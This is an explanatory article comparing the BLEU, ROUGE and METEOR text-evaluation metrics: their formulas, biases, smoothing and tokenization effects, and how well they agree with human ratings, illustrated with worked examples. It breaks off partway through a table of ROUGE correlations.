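# BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR: how the three n-gram metrics differ and where each is biased

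## What a reference-based score measures

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR score machine-written text (the candidate) by comparing it with a reference, a text usually written by a person for the same purpose. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the two texts share more words and word sequences. BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", appeared in 2002 and METEOR in 2005, both for machine translation. ROUGE appeared in 2004 for judging summaries. Researchers have since applied all three to many other kinds of text, from dialogue to medical reports. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate that matches the reference. ROUGE is based on recall, the share of the reference that the candidate matches. METEOR combines the two, with most of the weight on recall.

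*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring translations automatically because human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. It treats a translation as better the closer it is to a professional human one, which requires a collection of good reference translations and a numerical measure of closeness. Once the references exist, scoring another system takes almost no effort, and the same text always gets the same score.

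Closeness to a reference is an imperfect proxy for quality. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that a source sentence typically has many perfect translations, which differ in word choice and order. The references contain only one or a few of these, so the score reflects resemblance to particular wordings. None of the three formulas uses the source text or measures whether a statement is true.

Newer methods compare meanings through a neural network's internal representations of words, or use a large language model as a judge, but the older scores are still in use. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on translation. By 2025, language-model judges appeared in 46% of papers, slightly more than human evaluation did.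 Yang and colleagues suggest that BLEU and ROUGE persist partly because older datasets typically supply one reference per item, and overlap is a fast, repeatable way to use it. In 50 papers they checked by hand, only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric included the quality it was supposed to measure.

*Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (November 2026) compares 16 systems that write reports on chest X-rays, and lists their BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE scores side by side. The paper's own system leads on all of them, but the order of the other systems depends on the metric. EGMA scores higher than MLRG on METEOR (0.184 against 0.176), but lower on BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU (0.132 against 0.158), and on ROUGE-L (0.307 against 0.320). A researcher choosing between those two systems needs to know what each formula counts.

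### Tokens and n-grams

Before counting anything, a program splits each text into tokens. For these metrics a token is normally a word or a punctuation mark, but it can also be a fragment of a word or a single character. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of a yearly exercise that tests translation metrics against human ratings. The organisers ran BLEU on words, a variant of it on word fragments and a related metric on characters, and they switched to special tokenizers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These choices affect the score. If one program leaves a full stop attached to "budget" and another splits it off, only the second will match the word with a plain "budget".

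An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. A unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three. Take this sentence, which will serve as the reference in every worked example from here on:

> the committee approved the new budget on friday after debate

The sentence has ten words, or unigrams, with "the" occurring twice. It has nine bigrams ("the committee", "committee approved", "approved the" and so on), eight trigrams and seven 4-grams. A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams. The sentence has no capitals or punctuation, so tokenization does not affect these counts.

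Unigrams carry no information about word order, since any shuffle of the ten words has the same unigrams, but longer n-grams do. Papineni and colleagues associated unigram matches with adequacy (whether the translation conveys the content) and longer matches with fluency. *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, an overview of the research, similarly explains that longer n-grams are used because good output matches larger chunks of the reference as well as single words. In *METEOR*, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) considered longer n-grams too indirect a test of grammar. Their metric pairs up single words, then separately deducts from the score when the matched words are scattered or out of order.

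### Precision, recall and the ways to average them

Suppose a candidate has c tokens, the reference has r tokens, and m tokens match. Then:

- precision P = m / c
- recall R = m / r

The same definitions work for bigrams or longer sequences, with n-grams in place of tokens. Precision and recall can each be misleading when used alone. A candidate with only the word "the" has perfect precision against the reference above because that word matches, while a candidate containing the whole dictionary would have perfect recall.

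The usual remedy is to combine them in an F-measure, which Banerjee and Lavie took from C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on information retrieval:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, the reciprocal of a weighted average of 1/P and 1/R. The weight on recall is β²/(1 + β²). With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the formula reduces to F1 = 2PR/(P + R), or 2m/(c + r) in terms of the counts. With β = 3, recall gets nine tenths of the weight, and the formula becomes 10PR/(9P + R), as in the original METEOR.

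The type of mean matters most when one component is low. Take P = 0.9 and R = 0.1:

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Geometric | √(0.9 × 0.1) | 0.30 |
| Harmonic (F1) | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) | 0.18 |

A high component can make up for a low one in an arithmetic mean, but hardly at all in a harmonic mean such as F1, which can never exceed twice the smaller of precision and recall. If precision is 0.9 and recall is zero, the arithmetic mean is still 0.45, while the geometric and harmonic means are both zero. BLEU takes a geometric mean of precisions for several n-gram lengths, so a single zero precision makes the whole score zero.

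With β = 3, the formula gives 0.11 for the same P = 0.9 and R = 0.1, but 0.50 when recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.1. F1 is 0.18 in both cases. A recall-weighted score therefore penalizes missing words much more than surplus ones.

### How researchers test a metric

Such a formula reflects a guess about what people value in a text, and researchers test the guess by measuring how well the scores agree with human ratings of the same outputs. In the original test of BLEU, Papineni and colleagues compared five "systems", three commercial translation programs and two human translators. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 Chinese-English sentence pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

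Three correlation coefficients are common in this work, and all of them run from −1 to +1.

- **Pearson's r** measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations.
- **Spearman's ρ** is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it registers any consistently rising relationship, straight or curved.
- **Kendall's τ** looks at every pair of items. In the absence of ties it is the number of pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

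Five systems, for instance, make ten pairs. If a metric swaps two neighbours in the human ranking and gets everything else right, τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. Each falls by the same amount whether the two systems were nearly tied or far apart. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason the WMT organisers moved to Pearson for comparing systems in 2014: many systems score almost alike, and rank correlations penalise a metric heavily for ordering them differently. But one very bad or very good system can inflate Pearson's r, a problem that *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) describes as frequent in practice. WMT has since changed its method again. Lavie and colleagues compared systems two at a time and checked whether the metric supported the same statistical conclusion as the human ratings about which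 was better.

Agreement with human ratings also depends on whether the comparison is between systems or between single outputs. At the system level, each system gets one metric score for a whole test set and one average human rating, and the correlation is calculated across systems. At the segment level, each output, usually a sentence, has its own metric score and human rating. System-level correlation is usually much higher. Banerjee and Lavie measured both on translations of 920 Chinese sentences by seven systems. At the system level, Pearson's r was 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR. At the segment level, METEOR's average was 0.331. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites WMT 2018 results for translation into English, where BLEU's correlation was more than 0.9 at the system level and less than 0.5 at the segment level.

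Most of the gap comes from averaging. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". That sentence's score is unfairly low, but over a large test set such mismatches affect every system. If the errors on separate sentences are independent, averaging over n sentences shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, or about 30 for 920 sentences, while real differences between the systems stay the same size. Averaging also makes human ratings more reliable, since two judges often disagree about one sentence. When Banerjee and Lavie used ratings adjusted for differences between judges, METEOR's segment-level correlation on the Chinese data rose from 0.331 to 0.365.

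However, averaging removes only random errors. Papineni and colleagues assumed that the metric treats all systems alike. If a system always writes long outputs or prefers unusual synonyms, its scores will have the same error in sentence after sentence, and a larger test set will not cancel it. The biases in the following sections are of this kind.

High system-level correlations also depend partly on which systems are compared. Five points that include both weak translation programs and professional-grade human work are easy to rank. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only pairs of summarisation systems whose scores differed by the small margins typical of published research. Its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment in that setting was close to zero. This is more worrying than a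 low segment-level correlation, because researchers use the metric to interpret exactly these small margins between systems.

The usual pattern can break down when there are few systems. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of programs that turn structured facts into sentences, most system-level correlations were not statistically significant. All the sentence-level correlations were significant but moderate, mostly between 0.49 and 0.59. The highest was 0.73, between METEOR and ratings of whether the text conveyed the right meaning. Correlations also depend on which quality people rate. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites two older studies with different results. One found that automatic metrics track adequacy better than fluency, and the other found that most track fluency better than accuracy. A correlation is hard to interpret without its level, the set of systems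 and the question the judges were asked.

### One reference, five outputs

Five candidates for the reference sentence will make the differences between the metrics visible. Each has one obvious peculiarity.

| Output | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the committee approved the new budget on friday after debate | 10 |
| Truncated | the committee approved the new budget | 6 |
| Padded | the committee approved the new budget on friday after debate which members said had lasted several hours without any break | 20 |
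| Reordered | on friday after debate the committee approved the new budget | 10 |
| Paraphrase | the panel passed the new budget on friday following discussion | 10 |
| False statement | the committee rejected the new budget on friday after debate | 10 |

A reader who knows the reference is accurate would probably rank the reordered output and the paraphrase highest, since both report the same decision on the same day after the same debate. The truncated output is true but leaves out the day and the debate. That is a serious omission in a translation, though an editor who wanted a headline might like the shorter version best. The padded output is harder to rank because the reference alone cannot show whether the source text mentions the hours of debate. If it does, the extra words may be a fair addition; if it doesn't, the system made them up. Almost any reader would rank the false statement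 last because it reverses the committee's decision, even though it differs from the reference by only one word and the paraphrase differs by four.

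## BLEU: clipped precision and the brevity penalty

A BLEU score is the product of two numbers. The first is an average of the precision of a system's output on single words and on sequences of two, three and four words. The second, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output is shorter than the references.

### Clipped counts

Ordinary precision is easy to inflate by repeating words. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the", with "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat" as references. Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its ordinary precision is 7/7.

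Clipping treats a reference word as used up once a candidate word has matched it. BLEU credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Here "the" occurs twice in one reference and once in the other, so the limit is two and the clipped precision is 2/7. The denominator is still the candidate's full length of seven words, so the five surplus copies count as errors. Longer n-grams are clipped the same way.

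The paper's main example compares two translations of a Chinese sentence, with three human translations as references. The better candidate begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military" and continues "always obeys the commands of the party". The poorer one begins "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook" and ends "that party direct". Papineni and colleagues give the counts for words and bigrams, and the longer n-grams follow from the same sentences:

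| N-gram length | Better candidate | Poorer candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17/18 | 8/14 |
| 2 | 10/17 | 1/13 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 0/12 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 0/11 |

Only one word in the better candidate, "obeys", is missing from all three references. More than half of the words in the poorer candidate also match, but its only matching bigram is "it is". Longer n-grams therefore separate the two translations much more sharply than single words do.

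Clipping makes little difference on ordinary output. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, removed or replaced one part of BLEU at a time and compared the results with human rankings of 10,278 pairs of translated sentences. Without clipping, Kendall's τ fell only from 0.212 to 0.210. When they ranked whole systems, the average correlation did not change. Clipping mainly guards against repetitive output, and translation systems seldom produce anything as repetitive as the seven "the"s.

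### Pooling and averaging the precisions

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. For each n-gram length, a program adds up the clipped matches in all the candidate sentences, then divides by the total number of n-grams in those sentences:

pₙ = total clipped n-gram matches / total candidate n-grams

The matching still happens sentence by sentence, so a word in one translation can't match the reference for another. Suppose all 5 words of one translation match its references, and 18 of the 45 words of a second translation match its own. The pooled precision is 23/50, or 0.46, while the mean of the two sentence precisions is 0.70. In their 2001 IBM report, Papineni and colleagues describe pooling as a word-weighted average, since long sentences count for more than short ones.

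That leaves four precisions to combine, and they differ greatly in size. The documentation of sacreBLEU, a program that computes BLEU, includes the result of an English-German test: 54.4% for single words, 26.6% for bigrams, 14.9% for trigrams and 8.7% for 4-grams. Their arithmetic mean is about 26%, and more than half of it comes from single words. Papineni and colleagues found that precision typically falls roughly exponentially as n grows, and chose a geometric mean to allow for this:

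(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The English-German system scores 0.208, which researchers would usually multiply by 100 and report as 20.8. Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, raising any one of the n-gram precisions by a tenth lifts the score by about 2.4%. Raising 4-gram precision from 8.7% to 9.6% therefore has the same effect as raising single-word precision from 54.4% to 59.8%.

These choices were partly empirical. A maximum n-gram length of four gave the best agreement with the English-speaking judges, though three and five did about as well. The geometric mean correlated slightly better with the judges than the best arithmetic mean. Song and colleagues later found a small advantage for the arithmetic mean, which raised τ for single sentences from 0.212 to 0.229 and the average correlation for whole systems from 0.796 to 0.801. The system-level difference is too small to show which mean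 is better.

### Why BLEU has no recall

Precision penalizes extra words but not missing ones. The two-word candidate "of the" has perfect unigram and bigram precision against the three references in the military example.

The usual remedy is recall, but Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU allows several references. The references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do" together contain five different words. The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls all five, while the good translation "I always do" recalls only three. A translator has to choose one of the alternatives, and recall over the combined references penalizes that choice. Papineni and colleagues considered grouping synonyms and measuring recall on concepts, but thought this too complicated when references also differ in length and word order.

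This is a sound argument against pooling the references, but a weaker one against recall itself. A program can compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the best result, as METEOR does. "I always do" would then have perfect precision and recall, while the five-word candidate would have a precision of only 3/5. The problem also disappears with only one reference, the most common situation in translation research. In the sentence-level tests by Song and colleagues, the best four-gram variant used recall, with an arithmetic mean and no brevity penalty, and had a τ of 0.246, against 0.212 for standard BLEU. For whole systems, it did very slightly worse than BLEU.

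### The brevity penalty

BLEU compares lengths instead. In a follow-up study, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, call this "recall on length". If c is the total length of the candidates and r the total length of the references, the brevity penalty is:

- BP = 1 if c > r
- BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

With several references, r uses the one closest in length to each candidate sentence. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word candidate incurs no penalty. The complete formula is:

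BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The better military translation and its closest reference both have 18 words, so BP is 1. The translation's score is the fourth root of 17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15, or 0.50. A good translation can therefore score only half the maximum, even with three references.

For the five outputs about the committee's budget, the formula gives:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
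|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Padded | 10/20 | 9/19 | 8/18 | 7/17 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Reordered | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase | 6/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.41 |
| False statement | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 0.71 |

The truncated output has perfect precision, so its BLEU score equals the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 10/6) = 0.51. The false statement scores far above the paraphrase because it changes only one word, and each changed word stops every n-gram containing it from matching.

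### Why the penalty covers the whole corpus

Papineni and colleagues calculated the penalty once for the whole test set because calculating it for each sentence would be harsh on short sentences. Dropping one word from a four-word sentence gives a penalty of 0.72, while dropping one from a thirty-word sentence gives 0.97, for an average of 0.84. Adding the lengths first compares 32 words with 34 and gives a milder penalty of 0.94.

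The drawback is that long translations in one place can make up for short ones elsewhere. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues allowed a translation system to delete entire sentences. It deleted 8–10% of its input without a significant drop in its BLEU score.

They found a similar problem with Arabic-English systems tested on a mixture of news and weblogs. A mixed system did worse on each genre than a system trained for that genre, but scored one BLEU point higher on the combined test. The mixed system produced relatively long translations of the news, where the references were short, and this made up for its short translations of weblogs.

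Chiang and colleagues proposed capping each candidate sentence's contribution to c at the length of its reference, so that surplus words in one sentence can't offset missing words in another. Under this stricter penalty, the system that deleted sentences scored much lower, and the separately trained systems came out slightly ahead on the combined test. Average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.67 to 0.72. Standard BLEU still uses the original penalty.

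### Zero counts and smoothing

If any of the n-gram precisions is zero, the whole BLEU score is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, where at least one 4-gram will normally match somewhere, but it is common in single sentences. The poorer military translation has eight matching words but no matching trigrams, so its BLEU score is zero. A candidate of fewer than four words contains no 4-grams, so its 4-gram precision is 0/0. A program that treats this as zero gives the candidate a BLEU score of zero even if it is identical to its reference.

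Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, added one to both the number of matches and the total for every n-gram length above one. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared this method with six others. Three simple ones give quite different results for the military translations:

| Method | Poorer candidate | Better candidate |
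|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Replace each zero count with 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Replace the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Add one to matches and totals above single words | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The poorer candidate's score is more than three times as high with add-one smoothing as with the smallest constant. Add-one smoothing also raises the better candidate's score, even though that candidate had no zeros. A three-word text has no 4-grams, but add-one smoothing changes its 4-gram precision from 0/0 to 1/1, which gives it full credit.

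Chen and Cherry were concerned that short translations get inflated precision because their denominators are small. One of their own methods therefore gives shorter translations smaller substitute counts. Another averages each match count with the counts for neighbouring n-gram lengths, assuming these should be similar. A third combines the two. The remaining method, which Gao and He proposed in 2013, estimates the precision of longer n-grams from the rate at which precision falls between shorter ones.

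On data from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, any smoothing was much better than none. For translations into English, the segment-level τ was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The combined method did best, but the differences between methods were small. Song and colleagues got a similar benefit without smoothing by switching to an arithmetic mean, which doesn't fall to zero when one precision is zero.

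NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, lets developers choose among the smoothing methods that Chen and Cherry compared. *mteval-v13a.pl*, the official scoring script of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the halving method to segment scores by default. A single-sentence BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the smoothing method.

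### What the 2002 validation established

Papineni and colleagues scored their five systems on 500 sentences from 40 news stories, with two references for each sentence:

| Translator | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Commercial program 1 | 0.053 |
| Commercial program 2 | 0.083 |
| Commercial program 3 | 0.093 |
| Human, not a native speaker of Chinese or English | 0.193 |
| Human, native English speaker | 0.257 |

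The correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 come from ratings of 50 of these sentences, each in all five translations.

The English-speaking judges, whose ratings had the 0.99 correlation with BLEU, considered only readability and fluency. Their rating scale, printed in the 2001 report, came from a US government description of writing skills. Its levels range from vocabulary too poor for anything but "elementary needs" to the proficiency of a well-educated native writer, and none covers faithfulness to the source. The 0.99 is therefore evidence that BLEU tracked fluency. The native Chinese speakers could judge accuracy, and they found no reliable difference between the two human translators, although BLEU scored one a third higher.

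Papineni and colleagues also divided the 500 sentences into 20 blocks and scored each block separately. The differences between neighbouring systems were statistically significant, including the small one between the second and third programs. This is good evidence that BLEU would rank these five systems in the same order on similar text, but it doesn't show how well BLEU scores would match human judgments of other systems.

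Five systems are too few to establish much about that. With five points, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 0.999 for a correlation of 0.99, and from 0.51 to 0.997 for a correlation of 0.96. Even these wide intervals assume that the systems are a random sample from a larger population, which they were not.

The five BLEU scores also form two clusters, with the programs below 0.10 and the people above 0.19. The scores have a correlation of 0.95 with a variable that is 1 for a human translator and 0 for a program. Most of the apparent agreement could therefore come from the difference between human translators and the commercial programs of 2002. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, in the newsletter kaitchup, describes work by Mathur and colleagues (2020), who found that outlying systems of this kind had inflated some of BLEU's reported correlations.

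The 2001 report called the study an encouraging start and anticipated a larger one. The follow-up by Papineni and colleagues added Arabic, French and Spanish, but again with only five or six systems per language. The correlations remained high. Papineni's *Machine Translation Evaluation* reports 0.98 for Arabic, and for French 0.94 with adequacy and 0.99 with fluency. The similar results across languages are some evidence that the Chinese result was not due to chance, but the systems for each language again included at least one human translator alongside the machine translation programs.

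Lin and Och used eight machine translation systems from a 2003 Chinese-English evaluation and found lower correlations for BLEU, 0.77 with adequacy and 0.86 with fluency. BLEU computed on single words only correlated better with adequacy (0.86) but worse with fluency (0.81). They considered even eight systems too few to separate many of the metrics they compared.

### Why published scores may not be comparable

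Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same translations and publish different scores. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, demonstrated this with the output of one system from the 2017 WMT evaluation. For German-English translation, its BLEU score depended on how the program tokenized the text and whether it treated capital and lower-case letters as different:

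| Processing of output and reference | Case counts | Case ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Common external tokenizer | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| The same, with hyphenated compounds split | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| WMT's own tokenizer | 33.0 | 34.2 |

The lowest and highest scores for the same translations are three points apart. Tokenization alone changed the case-sensitive score by 0.5 to 1.8 points across twelve language directions, more than the gain many papers report for a new method. The scores also can't be converted simply, because WMT's tokenizer raised the German-English score but lowered the English-Russian one from 33.3 to 32.0.

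Numbers are one source of such differences. According to NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001), NIST's scoring program kept "$1,234.56" as one word, while IBM's BLEU split it into six. If a system writes "$1,234.65" by mistake, nothing matches under NIST's tokenization, but five of the six words match under IBM's.

Simplifying the reference along with the output is a more serious error. Many older translation systems replaced rare words with a general marker for unknown words. Post showed that doing the same to the reference would raise the English-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4, because every marker in the output could then match one in the reference.

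Implementations can also differ in how they choose the reference length. Papineni and colleagues used the closest reference, but NIST's script used the shortest until version 13 made the closest the default. Chiang and colleagues point out that the shortest-reference rule allows brief translations, and does so more as the number of references grows. Under the closest-reference rule, shortening a candidate can stop it from counting as too short. With references of 12 and 17 words, a 15-word candidate is compared with the longer one and counts as too short, but a 14-word candidate is compared with the shorter one and does not. With only one reference, all the rules give the same length. The score also depends on the number of references and the choice of test set. The 2014 English-German set, for example, exists in versions with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

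Papers often leave these details out. Post examined seven influential translation papers and could not determine the exact settings in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

Post wrote sacreBLEU to remove most of these choices. The program downloads the standard references itself, so researchers never process them. They supply ordinary, untokenized output, and the program applies WMT's tokenization to both sides. It then prints a signature that other researchers can use to reproduce the calculation. With the default settings of version 2.0.0, sacreBLEU prints:

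`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

This records one reference, case-sensitive matching, WMT's "13a" tokenizer and the halving method of smoothing. The entry "eff:no" means the program always uses all four n-gram lengths, even if the longer ones have no matches.

Readers need the signature as well as the program's name to know how a score was computed. The sacreBLEU class in the Python library string2string applies no tokenization unless the user asks for it. The version in Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score* uses the 13a tokenizer but leaves smoothing off by default, so it can give zero for a single sentence where the original program gives a positive score.

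## ROUGE: recall and the longest common subsequence

ROUGE in its original form divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the candidate. Lin (2004) presented ROUGE, short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", as a package of measures for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. The measures, ROUGE-N, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-W and ROUGE-S, differ in what they count as a match.

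### ROUGE-N

With one reference, the formula is:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams, with repeated n-grams clipped as in BLEU. The paraphrase of the committee sentence contains six of the reference's ten words and four of its nine bigrams, so it scores 0.60 on ROUGE-1 and 0.44 on ROUGE-2. ROUGE scores each n-gram length separately, so a summary with no matching 4-grams can still get a high ROUGE-1 score.

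Unlike BLEU, ROUGE scores each summary separately and then averages the scores. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, Graham (2015) considers this an advantage because researchers can apply ordinary significance tests to the separate scores.

Lin describes two ways to score a summary against several references. The general formula adds up the n-gram matches with all the references and divides by the total number of n-grams in them. This favours words that several references share, but no summary can reproduce every alternative wording, which was Papineni and colleagues' objection to recall. The other method, which the ROUGE package uses, compares the summary with one reference at a time and takes the highest score.

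The package also leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results, which is called jackknifing. Suppose a candidate scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 against three references. The best scores with one reference left out are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.47. Lin used this procedure because the only human summaries available were usually the references themselves. Each of those can be scored only against the others, so machine summaries should be scored against the same number of references. Other software may skip this step. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* uses the best match, which would be 0.5 here.

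### Matching words in order

Bigrams only register the order of neighbouring words. Lin illustrates the problem with the reference "police killed the gunman" and several four-word candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/6 |
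| gunman the killed police | 4/4 | 0/3 | 1/4 | 0/6 |

The first candidate, which a translation program produced, has a grammatical error, and the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-2 gives them the same score because "the gunman" is the only bigram that either shares with the reference. Lin and Och point out in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* that BLEU can't separate them either if it is limited to single words and bigrams.

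ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For the first candidate this is "police … the gunman", or three words. For the second it is only "the gunman". A program finds the length by filling in a grid with a row for each reference word and a column for each candidate word. If a cell's two words match, its value is one more than the value diagonally above and to the left. If not, it is the larger of the values directly above and to the left. The last cell contains the length of the LCS.

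With r words in the reference and c in the candidate, the scores are:

- recall = LCS / r
- precision = LCS / c

ROUGE-L is the F-measure of precision and recall computed from the longest common subsequence. All the sentences in Lin's example have four words, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. ROUGE-L can't exceed the F-measure for single words, since every word in a common subsequence is also a matching word.

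An LCS is a single sequence of words that appear in the same order in both sentences. "The gunman police killed" contains two pieces of the reference, "the gunman" and "police killed", but ROUGE-L can count only one because their order has changed. Read as a noun phrase, this candidate describes the same event as the reference, yet it gets the same score as the candidate that reverses the event.

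ROUGE-S counts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words in sentence order with any number of words between them. A text of L words has L(L − 1)/2 of these, so the four-word reference has six: "police killed", "police the", "police gunman", "killed the", "killed gunman" and "the gunman". Precision and recall work as before, with these pairs in place of words.

ROUGE-S separates all four candidates and ranks the one with the grammatical error first. But in longer texts, skip-bigrams include meaningless pairs such as "of in", so Lin also allowed a limit on the distance between the two words. ROUGE-S4 counts only pairs at most four words apart.

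The last candidate is the reference backwards. It has no matching pairs, so it scores zero on ROUGE-S, the same as a sentence that shares no words with the reference. ROUGE-SU also counts single words, so the backward sentence scores (0 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.4. However, ROUGE-SU fails to separate some of the candidates in Lin's example. "The gunman kill police" also scores 0.4, and the first and third candidates tie at 0.6.

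ROUGE-W is a version of ROUGE-L that favours unbroken runs. Take the reference A B C D E F G. The candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have an LCS of four, but only the first has the four words together. ROUGE-W gives a run of k words a credit of f(k), where f grows faster than k, and then applies the inverse function to return the result to the usual scale:

recall = f⁻¹(total credit / f(r))

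With f(k) = k², the first candidate gets 16 points and scores √(16/49) = 0.57. The second gets 1 point for each of four separate words and scores √(4/49) = 0.29. Lin's tests used a milder function, k^1.2, which would raise the second score to 0.45.

The recall scores for the five outputs about the committee's budget are:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
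| Padded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reordered | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| False statement | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The padded output has perfect ROUGE scores because surplus words don't lower recall, but its BLEU score is the second lowest. The reordered output has the highest BLEU score of the five, but its ROUGE-L is only 0.60 because the LCS includes the six words about the vote and not the four about the day and the debate.

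### Summaries of several sentences

For longer summaries, Lin computes the LCS sentence by sentence. The program compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and combines the matching words, counting each reference word once. Lin's example has the reference sentence w1 w2 w3 w4 w5 and two candidate sentences:

- w1 w2 w6 w7 w8, which matches w1 and w2
- w1 w3 w8 w9 w5, which matches w1, w3 and w5

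Together they match w1, w2, w3 and w5, so this "union LCS" gives a recall of 4/5. Using only the best-matching sentence, as an earlier measure did, would give 3/5. The program adds up the union matches for all the reference sentences, then divides the total by the length of the whole reference for recall and of the whole candidate for precision.

The score therefore depends on where sentences are split. If the reordered committee output had a line break after "debate", its two parts would match four and six words of the reference, and the union would cover all ten. Its ROUGE-L would rise from 0.60 to 1.00 with no change in wording.

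### Why recall suited the DUC evaluations

Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations sponsored by NIST. According to Lin, even a simple manual evaluation of a few qualities on that scale would take over 3,000 hours. The judges divided a human summary into units such as sentences or clauses and estimated how much of each unit's content the machine summary covered. The average across units was the machine summary's coverage score. Coverage is a form of recall, so a recall-based metric was the natural automatic substitute.

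DUC also set the length of the summaries, at about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words depending on the task, so a system couldn't raise its recall by writing more. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, give this as a reason for using recall on later NIST data, where the organisers cut every summary to the limit. When the candidates and references have the same lengths for every system, recall, precision and F1 depend only on the number of matching words, so all three rank the systems in the same order.

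Lin computed the correlation between each system's average ROUGE score and its average coverage score. These are some of the values of Pearson's r with a single reference:

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
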